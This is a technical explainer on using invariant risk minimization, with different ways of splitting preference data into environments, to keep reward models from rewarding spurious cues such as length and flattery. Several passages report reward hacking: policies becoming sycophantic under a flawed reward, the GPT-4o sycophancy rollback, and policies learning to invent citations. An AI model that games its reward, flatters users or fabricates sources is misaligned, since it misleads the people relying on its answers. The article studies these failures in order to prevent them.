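# Defining training environments for invariant reward models learned from preference data

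## Reward models, spurious attributes and environments

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models because people could never rate every response a model produces during training. The reward model itself learns from human choices between pairs of responses. It learns what people value, but it also learns any other attributes that tend to accompany the preferred responses, such as length or flattery.

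Invariant learning is a family of methods for removing spurious cues. A developer divides the training data into groups, called environments, and adds a penalty that grows when the model relies on a cue whose link to the human choice changes from group to group. Cues with a stable link are kept, so the result depends on how the data is divided. Preference data can be divided in several ways, and a cue whose link varies under one division may have a stable link under another.

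### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses and a label that says which one somebody preferred. Write $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use it in its ordinary form:

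$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, $m$. Training looks for the scores that make the loss

$$-\log \sigma(m)$$

as small as possible on average over all pairs. A margin of 0 means a coin flip and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 means the model gives the preferred response an 88% chance, and the loss drops to 0.13. If the model has the pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, the loss is 2.13.

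This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses to a prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that adding any function of the prompt to every score leaves the fit unchanged. The reward model can therefore learn to use a cue only if the cue helps distinguish the two responses to the same prompt.

The finished reward model then trains a language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in plain terms: the policy gets a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The standard objective, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out along with its solution, is the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how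 far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the model it started as, $\pi_0$. The best possible policy under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words, training takes the starting model's answers and reweights them, exponentially, by their scores.

### How length and flattery get into the reward

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives example responses to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. One reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." Another makes the same three points in 41 words instead of 10, with asides about jogging and cortisol. In a separate example, a flattering answer opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the question.

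An annotator who works through thousands of pairs and always picks the more complete answer will usually pick the longer one, because complete answers tend to be longer. The reward model can then lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher, even though the annotator wasn't judging length. On the exercise question, it may prefer the 41-word version only because of its length. The model can learn to reward flattery in the same way, if the warmer of two responses also tends to be the more helpful one. It can also learn this more directly, from annotators who like compliments.

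Length and flattery in these examples are spurious attributes, properties of responses that predict the label but are not what the reward should measure. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls them shortcuts. A convenient measure of how well an attribute predicts the label is its agreement rate, the share of pairs in which the response with more of the attribute is preferred. For an attribute that is either present or absent, only pairs in which the two responses differ count. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork collection, a widely used pool of preference data. When only one response used list-style formatting, people preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time.

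These effects are modest, but a reward model can rely on them more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to strengthen one attribute while keeping the rest unchanged, then asked both people and reward models to choose. Across five attributes, the average correlation between the attribute and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Formatting was a partial exception, since people liked the list versions nearly as much as the reward models did. Whether an attribute counts as spurious is a judgment about what the reward is for, and the data alone cannot settle it.

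Collecting more of the same data does not stop a reward model from relying on spurious attributes. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) splits the margin into a core part, on which the preference depends, and a spurious part. The analysis covers a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, but the loss has the same logistic form as a reward model's. The spurious part gets weight if spurious differences predict the winner on average, or if they correlate with core differences, as length does with completeness. Both conditions are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so they remain even with unlimited pairs.

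The exponential formula above determines how a policy responds to such a reward. Suppose flattery earns an answer 0.5 extra points, all else equal, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{5}$, or about 148, so a model that flattered in 1% of its answers before training does so in about 60% afterward. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward hacking most commonly exploits writing style, especially length.

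Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that optimization makes a behavior more frequent exactly when the behavior correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the starting model's own answers. To measure how often public reward models favor agreement with a user who is wrong, they generated 64 responses per prompt that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

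In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes that weakened its main reward signal, probably increased the sycophancy.

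Finding a spurious attribute and penalizing it only partly solves the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favors verbose answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize verbosity. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty, its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Invariant learning needs data in which the link between spurious attributes and the label varies, but it does not need a list of those attributes.

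### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduce the idea with pictures of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well in training by recognizing the landscape, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. The link between grass and "cow" is strong in both countries but differs in strength, while the link between the animal's shape and "cow" stays the same. If training keeps the two countries separate and accepts only features that support the same best classifier in both, it excludes grass. Pooled training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization, combines the photographs and does not use this difference.

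Taken literally, this condition means solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. The practical version has the name IRMv1. Let $R^e(r)$ be the average Bradley-Terry loss of reward model $r$ on the pairs in environment $e$. Then the objective is

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_{e}\Big[\,R^e(r) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot r)\big\|^2\Big]$$

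The first term is the ordinary loss, summed over environments. The second is the invariance penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which the developer sets. The dummy scale $w$ multiplies every score, and hence every reward margin. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ shows whether stretching or shrinking all the margins in an environment would lower the loss there. If the gradient is zero in every environment, the same scale is best in all of them.

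The dummy scale $w$ always stays at 1. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, stress that it is not trainable and that the penalty acts by changing $r$. Arjovsky and colleagues hold it fixed because, if $w$ could move, training could shrink the scores, enlarge $w$ to compensate, and drive the penalty toward zero without changing the predictions.

The IRMv1 penalty is easy to calculate for a reward model whose score depends only on which response is longer. The margin is $+c$ when the longer response is preferred and $-c$ when it is not. If the longer response is preferred in a fraction $p$ of pairs (the agreement rate), the loss is smallest at $c = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For two environments of equal size with agreement rates of 70% and 90%, the best values of $c$ are 0.85 and 2.20. The pooled data has an agreement rate of 80%, so pooled training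 gives $c = 1.39$. At that value, the gradient with respect to the dummy scale, $c\,(\sigma(c)-p)$, is +0.14 in the first environment and −0.14 in the second. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why pooled training stops there. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of 0.038.

Ignoring length ($c = 0$) reduces the penalty to zero but raises the summed loss from 1.00 to 1.39, so it beats the pooled solution only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 10. For a cue with an agreement rate of 75% in both environments, the best value of $c$ is 1.10 in each. Both gradients vanish there, so the penalty is zero whatever the value of $\lambda$.

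Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on images of handwritten digits, with a label that matched the digit's shape 75% of the time. They colored the images so that color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test. A model trained on the two environments pooled together reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far from the 75% that a perfect shape-only classifier would get.

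In that experiment the researchers made the environments themselves, and the method has no step for finding them. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the data arrive already divided, for example by place, time or measuring conditions. The formula accepts any division, but the method can work only if the spurious correlations change between environments and the wanted ones stay the same.

### Five kinds of split

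A split is a rule that assigns every preference pair to an environment. Some splits use information that is already recorded during data collection. The Skywork collection pools several source datasets, each from a single project with its own collection protocol. A single dataset may also contain annotation batches, which were labeled by different groups of people or date from different rounds. Community Alignment, one of the two human preference datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues study, has a second recruitment wave designed to bring in more people with less formal education. Prompts can also be grouped by domain. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 46.0% of the pairs are general, 21.9% concern code, 19.9% are multilingual and 12.2% concern science and engineering. Domains can overlap with annotation batches. One company labeled the multilingual pairs and another labeled the rest, so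 splitting this dataset by domain also partly splits it by annotator.

The remaining splits do not depend on such records. In a constructed split, researchers pick a known attribute and sample or edit the data so that its agreement rate differs between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues did this for text classification by inserting an artificial token that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The same method works for preference pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a sycophantic opening to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic-HH, a public preference dataset. If the insertions are independent, the agreement rate is about 94%. A second copy with 60% and 40% would have a rate of about 69%, and the two copies would form a constructed split.

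In environment inference, an algorithm assigns examples to environments, typically using the errors of an already trained model. It can run on any preference data, including PRISM, the other dataset used by Verhoeven and colleagues. This dataset is unrelated to the PRISM training method of Ye and colleagues.

| Kind of split | What defines it | Metadata it needs | Dataset example |
|---|---|---|---|
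| Source datasets | The project and protocol behind each pair | Name of the source dataset | Skywork collection, with HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard among its sources |
| Annotation batches | The collection round or the recruited group of annotators | Round, date or annotator group | Community Alignment, first and second recruitment waves |
| Prompt domains | The subject or task of the prompt | A domain tag for each prompt | HelpSteer3-Preference: general, code, multilingual, science and engineering |
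| Constructed split | A different agreement rate for a known attribute in each environment | A measurement of that attribute in every response | Anthropic-HH with a sycophantic opening added at two different rates |
| Environment inference | The output of an algorithm | None beyond the pairs and their labels | PRISM dataset with its user and model records set aside |

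## What a split must change and what it must leave alone

If a developer wants a reward model to ignore length and keep scoring quality, the split must meet two conditions. The first is variation, which means that the link between length and the label differs between environments. The second is stability, which means that the link between quality and the label stays the same, because the penalty applies to every link that changes, including those the developer wants to keep.

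Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, put both into formulas. Let $Y$ be the label, $Q$ the difference in real quality between the two responses, $A$ the difference in a spurious attribute, and $E$ the environment. $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach from the information after the bar. For a fixed split, the conditions are

$$\text{stability: } H(Y \mid Q, E) = H(Y \mid Q), \qquad \text{variation: } H(Y \mid A) - H(Y \mid A, E) \ge C > 0$$

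Stability means that the environment doesn't help predict the preference once the quality difference is known. Variation means that the environment does help when only the lengths are known. Lin and colleagues prove, for a model that switches features on or off and a penalty close to IRMv1, that both conditions are necessary and, with some technical assumptions, sufficient. Training drops a feature it should keep if stability fails, and keeps a feature it should drop if variation fails.

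### How far the agreement rate has to move

Suppose again that the reward depends only on length, and that it gives the longer response a margin of $D$. If two environments of equal size have agreement rates of 60% and 80%, training on the pooled data gives $D = 0.847$. The gradients with respect to the dummy scale are then +0.085 in the first environment and −0.085 in the second, and the penalty is 0.014. If both environments had a rate of 70%, the penalty would be zero.

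The penalty on the pooled solution grows with the square of the gap between the two rates. When the rates lie $\delta$ above and below their average, the penalty is $2D^2\delta^2$, so a gap one tenth as wide makes it one hundredth as large. Dropping length raises the summed loss by 0.165. With rates of 60% and 80%, dropping length beats the pooled solution once $\lambda$ exceeds about 11, but with rates of 69% and 71%, $\lambda$ must exceed about 1,150.

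Values of $\lambda$ that high are risky, because in a finite sample even the quality link never matches exactly across environments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* They took three environments in which the wanted feature matched the label 75% of the time, then shifted those rates by half a percentage point or less to imitate sampling noise. Strictly enforcing the invariance constraint produced a model that scores everything zero. IRMv1 behaved normally for small $\lambda$ but collapsed abruptly to the same useless model as $\lambda$ grew.

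A narrow gap is also harder to detect. With agreement rates near 70%, reducing the standard error of the difference to 2 percentage points takes about 1,050 pairs per environment, while reducing it to 20 points takes only about 10. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian data, the number of examples needed similarly grows as the inverse square of the separation between environments. At zero separation, even unlimited data may not identify the wanted features. They conclude that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

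Merging environments can remove a difference in their agreement rates. Suppose three source datasets have agreement rates of 60%, 80% and 70%, and a developer combines the first two, which are equally large, to get bigger environments. Both environments now have a rate of 70%, so the penalty on length is gone. Invariant risk minimization builds on an earlier statistical method from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). That paper describes pooling as a trade-off that gains statistical power but loses some ability to identify the right predictors.

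### Attributes that vary together

A split can fail even when each attribute's agreement rate differs between environments. Suppose length has an agreement rate of 60% in one environment and 80% in the other, while flattery has 80% in the first and 60% in the second, and that length and flattery are unrelated given which response won. When the same response is both longer and more flattering, it wins 86% of the time in both environments. A reward that gives each attribute 0.90 points has a margin of 1.79 on those pairs, which matches that win rate, and a margin of 0 on pairs where the longer response is less flattering. Its penalty is therefore zero. Pooled training finds the same reward, so the split does not change what is learned.

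In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) give a criterion that rules this out, called falsity exposure. It requires that no function of the spurious attributes, including a combination of several, predicts the label equally well in every environment. They prove that if such a function exists, the best solution under the invariance constraint uses it alongside the wanted features.

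A third environment in which both rates are 60% would show that the combination is not invariant, since a response that is longer and more flattering would win only 69% of the time there. In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, each additional environment can expose at most one more direction in the space of spurious attributes, so two environments expose at most one direction, and ten attributes need at least eleven environments. In the linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, the number of environments required also grows with the number of dimensions, though they remark that two were often enough in their experiments.

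Zhou and colleagues suggest a quick check before training, which finds the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments and takes the median of those ranges. For preference pairs, it would be more useful to look at every attribute's agreement rate in each environment, because the median can be near zero when length's correlation with the label varies widely, or large when it doesn't vary at all. Neither check would catch the combination of length and flattery described above.

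### Different topics, same correlation

A split can separate very different material and still fail on variation. If one environment contains coding prompts and the other contains medical questions, they will differ in vocabulary, formatting and typical answer length, and a simple classifier could tell them apart almost without error. But if the longer response wins 70% of the time in both, the penalty on length is zero.

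Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate these two kinds of difference. Diversity shift is the appearance of features in one environment that are absent from the other. Correlation shift is a change in how features that occur in both relate to the label. For two environments with distributions $p$ and $q$, they define correlation shift as

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

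where $\mathcal{T}$ contains the features that occur in both. Let $z$ record which of two responses is longer. With agreement rates of 60% and 80%, the formula gives 0.2, which is just the gap between the rates. For the split into coding and medicine, the diversity shift in topic is 1, the largest possible value, and the correlation shift in length is 0.

Their benchmark includes four image collections that mainly show diversity shift. One, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Across the four, invariant risk minimization averaged 70.3% accuracy and pooled training averaged 70.5%. Most of the methods tested beat pooled training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

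Another reason to discount differences in topic is that both responses in a reward model's training pair answer the same prompt, so topic alone cannot favor either of them. A domain split is useful only if something else changes along with the domain, such as how often annotators prefer the longer answer. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which uses the same distinction, traces correlation shift to a hidden variable correlated with both the features and the label. In preference data, that variable could be the annotators' patience or how much detail a typical question calls for.

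Random splits fail because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, two random subsets of a dataset follow the same distribution, so any difference between them is noise. They also note that the makers of the standard handwritten digit dataset shuffled it to mix the writers evenly, which discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to another. Merging preference data from several sources without recording where each pair came from loses the same kind of information.

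### Splitting 1,000 pairs by outcome

The easiest way to get a large gap in length's agreement rate is to sort the pairs by whether the longer response won. The rate is then 100% in one environment and 0% in the other. This is the largest possible variation, but stability depends on how quality and length are correlated.

In two hypothetical datasets of 1,000 pairs each, the longer response won 700 times and the better response won 750 times. In the second dataset but not the first, the winner was more likely to be the better response when it was also the longer one.

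| | Quality and length unrelated among winners | Quality and length related among winners |
|---|---|---|
| Winner is better and longer | 525 | 600 |
| Winner is better and shorter | 225 | 150 |
| Winner is worse and longer | 175 | 100 |
| Winner is worse and shorter | 75 | 150 |
| Better response's win rate where the longer one won | 75% | 86% |
| Better response's win rate where the shorter one won | 75% | 50% |

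In the unrelated dataset, quality predicts the label equally well in both environments, and the penalty doesn't affect it. In the related dataset, quality predicts the label well in one environment and no better than chance in the other. The split created this difference by assigning the smaller environment all 150 pairs in which a long, better answer lost. The annotators judged quality the same way in both environments.

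Under this split, a reward that depends only on quality, with the pooled margin of 1.10, has a penalty of 0.089, about six times the penalty on length in the example with 60% and 80%.

Chen and colleagues analyze this kind of split and assume the favorable case, in which wanted and spurious features are independent once the label is known. They also require each group to contain the labels in the same proportions. Preference pairs meet that requirement automatically if the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so the main concern is the independence assumption. It is reasonable for a sycophantic opening that researchers insert at random, but much less so for length, since complete answers tend to be long.

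### Metadata and labels

Whether stability is at risk therefore depends on what the split uses. A split made from metadata uses facts settled before the annotator chose, such as the source dataset, the recruitment wave or the subject of the prompt, while one made from the label uses the choice itself or something that follows from it.

Peters and colleagues' rule is that data may be divided by any variable that the label does not influence, directly or through other variables. The distribution of the label given its true causes is then the same in every part. Pairs can therefore be sorted by date or prompt, but not by which response won. The rule also excludes some variables that look like metadata, such as a rating of how strongly the annotator prefers the winner or a flag for whether a second annotator agreed with the first, because both depend on the annotator's choice. The rule ensures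 only this stability. Peters and colleagues leave open how much such a split helps to identify the causes, and a split by day of the week could satisfy the rule without helping at all.

In the extreme case, the environment completely determines the label. Lin and colleagues prove that stability then fails, because $H(Y \mid Q, E)$ is zero while $H(Y \mid Q)$ is not.

Metadata can break stability too. Lin and colleagues exclude any variable that directly causes the label, which would include the instructions given to annotators if those differ between source datasets. They saw a milder version of the problem when classifying land cover from satellite data, with all test locations in Africa. Their method, which builds environments from metadata, reached 66.1% accuracy with latitude and longitude and 62.5% with climate measurements, which themselves carry information about land cover. Pooled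 training reached 58.3%.

Another of their tests used harmless metadata and varied how much of it was available. The model had to recognize smiling in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, and the method never saw the gender labels. When environments were built from one other annotated trait, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as for pooled training. It rose to 63.5% with four traits and 67.3% with seven. Ordinary invariant risk minimization, given environments based on gender, reached 75.0%. So unrelated metadata can supply much of the variation that a split on the known attribute would give, at least when several traits are available.

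In preference data, unlike in these image tasks, the unwanted feature can be a true cause of the label. Annotators who enjoy compliments may choose an answer because it flatters them. The rule of Peters and colleagues would then keep flattery along with quality. The penalty can act on flattery only if the taste for compliments differs between groups of annotators, and such a difference also changes the link between quality and the label.

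For example, suppose quality is worth 1.5 points to every annotator, flattery is worth 0.2 points in one group and 1.0 in the other, and the two attributes are unrelated across pairs. Between the first group and the second, flattery's agreement rate rises from 53% to 65%, and the better response's win rate falls from 82% to 77%. A reward that uses only quality beats the pooled solution once $\lambda$ exceeds about 34, and one that uses only flattery does so once $\lambda$ exceeds about 226. A developer can still remove flattery and keep quality here, but only with $\lambda$ between those two values.

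### When the conditions hold in training

Even a split that satisfies both conditions does not guarantee a good result, partly because IRMv1 is only an approximation. Kamath and colleagues studied a simplified version of the colored digits, with one feature for shape and one for color, and found cases where IRMv1 does worse than pooled training on new data. One of these cases uses the logistic loss, as reward models do. In the equivalent preference problem, the better response wins 95% of the time in both environments, and the longer response wins 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Pooled training gives length a weight of 1.73. A solution that gives length a weight of 2.04 has zero penalty in both environments and a lower loss than the solution that ignores length, so a large $\lambda$ increases the reliance on length. This happens only if quality predicts the label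 more than about 92% of the time. Few preference datasets are likely to be that clean, so the failure is probably rare in reward modeling.

Computation can also be an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct environments in which exhaustive search finds the right feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

The more basic limit, which Kamath and colleagues prove, is that a predictor can be invariant across infinitely many training environments and still not be invariant across the rest. In their counterexample, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time throughout training, while color's rate of disagreement takes every value between 0 and 30%. A predictor that uses shape is therefore invariant across the training environments. Beyond the training range, color's rate stays at 30% while shape's climbs from 10%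 toward 100%, a change that nothing in the training environments indicates.

A reward model could have the same problem with a cue such as citations. Answers with citations might win at the same rate in every training environment because the people or models that wrote them cited real sources. A policy rewarded for citations can learn to invent them, and its answers then form a new environment in which citations no longer predict which answer wins.

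Kamath and colleagues also prove that almost any two different training environments are enough to determine what is invariant across a family of environments, if the family's probabilities vary analytically with some parameters. This condition excludes the abrupt change of direction in the counterexample. The result holds for the ideal form of invariant risk minimization with finitely many possible inputs and labels. For the form that IRMv1 approximates, their proof requires a continuum of training environments.

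*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) gives conditions under which the ideal form achieves the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments. One is that whatever is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, which the paper describes as "not generally satisfied." Another is that the training environments together cover every value of the wanted features. Preference data would therefore have to include answers as good, and as bad, as any the policy will later produce.

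## Inferring environments without labels

A preference dataset may lack metadata that separates pairs by how well length or flattery predicts the label. Environment inference tries to recover this separation from the pairs alone, usually by using the errors of a reference model. This model is trained in the ordinary way, and developers hope it relies on the spurious attribute.

### Searching for the worst split

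Invariant risk minimization takes the environments as given and looks for a model with a low penalty. EIIL, the method introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), first fixes a model and then finds the environments that maximize its penalty.

Pooled training produces the reference model $\tilde r$, which then stays frozen. Every example $i$ gets a number $q_i(1)$ between 0 and 1, its share in the first environment, and the rest, $q_i(2) = 1 - q_i(1)$, is its share in the second. The shares start at random, and gradient steps adjust them to maximize

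$$C(q) = \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \Big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde r(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $w$ is the dummy scale from the IRMv1 penalty. The algorithm then draws each example's environment at random, using its share as the probability. A new model trains from scratch on those environments, with invariant risk minimization or any other method that needs them. Creager and colleagues also tried updating the model and the shares in alternation, but saw no benefit.

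Their Proposition 1 covers the ideal case, in which the reference model uses only a spurious attribute. The penalty is based on the constraint that examples with the same model output should have the same average label in both environments. Putting the examples where the attribute agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other violates this constraint as much as any split can. A new model can satisfy the constraint on that split by ignoring the attribute.

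Colored MNIST, the benchmark of colored digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows how much stronger this split can be than a hand-made one. Among digits of one color, 90% have the positive label in one of the original environments and 80% in the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the environments instead separate digits whose color matches the label from those whose color doesn't, the shares are 100% and 0%, the largest possible gap.

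Creager and colleagues discarded the original environment labels and ran EIIL on the pooled digits. The resulting model reached 68.4% test accuracy, slightly above the 65.5% that invariant risk minimization reached with the original environments.

A second dataset, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the 4,795 training images appear over water, and only 56 appear over land. A third dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labeled for toxicity. Models trained on the pooled data do poorly on comments that mention certain identity groups. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the final model was trained with group distributionally robust optimization, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

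| Dataset and measure | Pooled training | EIIL | Same final method with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, accuracy in the worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On Waterbirds, EIIL placed most of the birds on the unusual background in the same inferred environment without seeing the background labels. Average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%.

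### The same calculation for preference pairs

Creager and colleagues work with classifiers, so what follows is a derivation from their objective and not a result of theirs. Let $m_i$ be the reference model's reward margin on pair $i$. With the dummy scale, the loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(w\,m_i)$, and its gradient at $w = 1$ is

$$g_i = -\,m_i\,\sigma(-m_i)$$

This is negative when the reference model ranks the pair correctly and positive when it ranks the pair the wrong way round. Writing $q_i$ for the share in the first environment, the objective becomes

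$$C(q) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\Big|\sum_i q_i\,g_i\Big| + \Big|\sum_i (1-q_i)\,g_i\Big|\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |g_i|$$

The two sides are equal only if all gradients within each environment have the same sign. The best split therefore puts every correctly ranked pair in one environment and every misranked pair in the other, regardless of their margins.

Suppose the reference model scores only length, and the longer response wins 800 of 1,000 pairs. Pooled training gives correctly ranked pairs a margin of +1.39 and a gradient of −0.28 each, and misranked pairs a margin of −1.39 and a gradient of +1.11 each. The gradients sum to −222 and +222, so they cancel over all pairs. Putting correctly ranked and misranked pairs in separate environments gives an objective of 0.44, compared with 0.14 for two equal-sized environments in which the longer response wins 70% and 90% of pairs.

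The result depends on dividing by the total number of pairs, as the objective above does. Dividing by the size of each environment instead could move the boundary away from a margin of zero. Still, Creager and colleagues got the same kind of split with a shortcut on CivilComments, where the gradient search was slow. They sorted examples into bins by the reference model's output and then divided each bin by label. The resulting environments were the reference model's errors and its correct predictions.

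With a reference model that scores only length, EIIL thus reproduces the split by whether the longer response won, including the risk that it distorts the link between quality and the label. The IRMv1 objective adds up the average loss of each environment, so the two count equally even if one is much smaller. With this weighting, the longer response wins half the time overall, and the ordinary loss gives length no weight even without the penalty. This may be why methods that give more weight to a reference model's errors can work too.

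### When quality is the stronger cue

A real reward model uses both length and quality, which can reverse the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the better response wins 75% of the time and the longer one 70%, with quality and length unrelated among the winners. Pooled training gives quality 1.10 points and length 0.85. When the two cues conflict, quality outweighs length by 0.25 points, so the reference model always ranks the better response first.

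The misranked pairs are then the 250 in which the worse response won. The longer response won 70% of those (175) and 70% of the other 750 (525). Length has the same agreement rate in both environments, while quality goes from 100% to 0%, so a reward model trained on this split keeps length and drops quality. If the overall rates were reversed, with 75% for length and 70% for quality, the model would keep quality and drop length, as the developer wants.

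Creager and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they varied the label noise in Colored MNIST. Color matches the label 85% of the time on average, and shape matches it more often as the noise falls. With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat invariant risk minimization with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than invariant risk minimization but better than pooled training. Below 10%, it failed while pooled training did well. The calculation above would put the switch at 15%, where color and shape are equally reliable. When the researchers replaced the reference model with a hand-coded one that used only color, EIIL did well at every noise level.

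A synthetic test in ZIN, the study by Lin and colleagues, follows the same pattern. The spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the data and 70% in the second, or about 85% overall. EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 25.8% to 49.2% when the wanted feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, but lowered it from 57.3% to 16.8% when that agreement was 90%.

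This is a problem for preference data. A developer who has already filtered out careless annotators and balanced response lengths has probably made quality the stronger cue, so EIIL is more likely to remove it. Attributes in real responses vary by degree, so the reversal would be less complete than in the example, but EIIL would still shift the reward model away from quality.

In a later thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) describes the method as still relying on an assumption. It does not require anybody to know the environments, but it assumes that the reference model is not robust to the change of interest.

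### What else the misranked pairs contain

When the reference model relies on length, some of the pairs it misranks are exceptions to the rule that longer is better. Others are close calls between two responses of similar quality, and some have the wrong label.

Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and annotators choose the worse response 15% of the time regardless of length. A reference model that ranks by length misranks 360 of 1,000 labeled pairs. In 255 of these the shorter response really is better, and in the other 105 the annotator made a mistake. If the longer response is better in 90% of pairs, the model misranks 220, and the shorter response really is better in only 85 of them.

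Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of the error rate. Two annotators who err independently at rate $\varepsilon$ agree on a fraction $1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of pairs.

| Annotator error rate | Agreement between two annotators | Real exceptions among misranked pairs, if longer is better in 70% | The same, if longer is better in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 89% | 68% |
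| 15% | 74.5% | 71% | 39% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 56% | 25% |

A developer can estimate the agreement by having a second person label a few hundred pairs. The formula probably understates the error rate, because people make more mistakes on hard pairs. If annotators guess on 30% of pairs and are always right on the rest, their error rate is 15%, but two annotators agree on 85% of pairs. Some disagreements also come from differences in taste, and the developer can't tell these from mistakes by collecting a second label.

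The more closely length tracks quality, the larger the share of labeling errors in the misranked environment. In the case with 15% errors and longer responses better in 90% of pairs, the better response is preferred in 39% of the misranked pairs and 98% of the others. The penalty therefore discourages the reward model from relying on quality as well as length. Because the two environments count equally in training, each of the 220 misranked pairs also has about 3.5 times the weight of a correctly ranked one.

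Annotator mistakes on easy pairs affect the search most. If the annotator picked a much worse response, the reference model's margin might be −3, which gives a gradient of 2.86. A close call with a margin of −0.1 has a gradient of 0.05. The search moves each pair's share in proportion to its gradient, so it assigns the mislabeled pair quickly, while the close call's share may still be near 50% when the search stops.

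How long the reference model trains also matters. In the Waterbirds experiment, a model trained on the pooled data eventually classified every training image correctly, which left no errors to separate. Creager and colleagues found that a reference model with less training worked better, and suspect that networks learn easy features such as the background first. A reward model that makes many passes over the same pairs could likewise memorize those in which the shorter response was preferred.

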